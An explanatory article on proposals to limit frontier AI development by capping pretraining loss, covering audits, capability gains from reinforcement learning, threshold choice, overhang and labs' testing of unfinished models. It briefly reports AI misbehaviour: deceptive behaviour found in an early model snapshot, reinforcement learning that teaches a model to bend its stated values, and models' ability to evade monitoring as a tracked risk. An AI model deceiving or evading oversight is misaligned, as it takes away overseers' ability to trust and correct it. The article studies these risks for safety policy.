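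Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out hidden ability. They expect auditors to catch blatant attempts to evade the limit and developers to amend the standard over time. They are less sure about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new tokenizer or a different training objective. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, for example, a different objective probably raised perplexity but helped with fine-tuning. An auditor would struggle to tell a useful change of objective from one meant to evade the limit.

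### Ability added after pretraining

Kaplan's main objection is that a loss limit doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
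| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound.

These examples show that ability can grow a lot at constant loss. Ivanov estimated how fast, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted each model's capability score to two variables, the loss of its base model and its release date:

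score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same ratio held at the frontier, holding loss fixed would slow progress to about 52% of its former speed, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially once developers could improve models only without lowering the loss. They would move effort and compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up.

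The two kinds of measure also diverged in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster while two capability indexes stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that differences in how well models use additional output tokens could explain the mismatch. This is a hypothesis in a research note, but the mismatch matters because a loss limit and a capability limit set at the same time could take effect many months apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that an earlier speed-up in capabilities roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little over those years.

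Kaplan also thinks limiting only pretraining could make development more dangerous, because companies would train smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning. He believes reinforcement learning is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

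The disagreement is partly about which training stage creates abilities that are harder to control. Pachocki's argument about monitoring favors limiting pretraining, since reinforcement learning on written reasoning leaves a record that people can read. But he also warns that enough training on very hard goals can teach a model to bend its stated values to fit those goals, and he thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably included an example of this. That warning gives Kaplan some support.

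Larsen and colleagues accept that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor the proposal because other limits can be added to a standard that already exists. Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's capability score after post-training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also plans to track AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring.

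Unlike loss, a capability score can be measured only after post-training, when the expensive pretraining run is over. Developers can use the score to stop a release or restrict internal use, but they would have to forecast the score to use it to stop a pretraining run.

### Choosing the level

Nobody knows the loss at which a particular danger begins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. According to Larsen and colleagues, the difficulties Pachocki himself listed include that nobody knows how low the loss can go and that loss isn't tied to evaluations developers can act on. O'Shei adds that perplexity can't show what an agent will do when someone gives it access to other software.

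Past results offer little help in setting a limit. The losses that Pachocki links to cybersecurity and mathematics became known only after a model had reached them, and he doesn't list specific abilities for his range of 0.68 to 0.70. A developer could set a limit slightly below the loss of its best current model, test the next model thoroughly, and then decide on the next step. This assumes each step is small enough for testing to catch new dangers in time, but an ability could appear suddenly within any step.

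Larsen and colleagues answer that developers don't need to know the danger level to justify slowing down now, because alignment and security are already inadequate. In their view, the unknown level affects when to apply a limit, and they think developers should apply one now. Readers who disagree about the timing have less reason to accept an arbitrary number.

A limit could also create an overhang, a stock of better training methods that companies have discovered but not yet used. If the limit ended or one company broke it, the next run could use all of them at once and nearly return to the old trend. Others could also steal the methods or get them through leaks. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. They think the delay is worth having even without that restriction, unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does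 good.

### What developers do with unfinished models

Developers already test models for dangerous abilities before training ends. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes tests on several snapshots, including versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much deceptive behavior in an early snapshot that it advised against releasing that snapshot. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

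Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required a full assessment of any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. Effective compute counts better methods as extra compute, so it is closely related to loss. Under Microsoft's scaling law for MAI-Base-2, for example, four times the compute would lower the final loss by about 0.024. The policy also called for informal forecasts of whether further training would change the test results before the next full assessment. A forecast could influence a safety decision, but the policy gave no formula for it.

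Outsiders rarely see results from unfinished models. One exception may be a METR chart of Anthropic's models, which includes a "Model 3 Early" with the same date as a public model. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user infers that the two are checkpoints of the same pretrained model. They differ by less than 2 points on a capability index, which is about three weeks of progress. Anthropic's published loss curve also includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026.

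In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its policy's safety threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic based its judgement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The judgement covers several future models, and the filing doesn't tie it to a predicted loss.

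Both companies have also delayed work on new models. OpenAI said on 30 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it named no outside verifier in its statement. In late November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI improving itself. Pachocki had written in September that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary. He also called large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and asked for mandatory safety standards that auditors or governments could enforce.

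Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a rule that a company wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. With that access, evaluators could record a loss forecast before a run starts and check it against the checkpoints, which they couldn't do with only a company's published chart.
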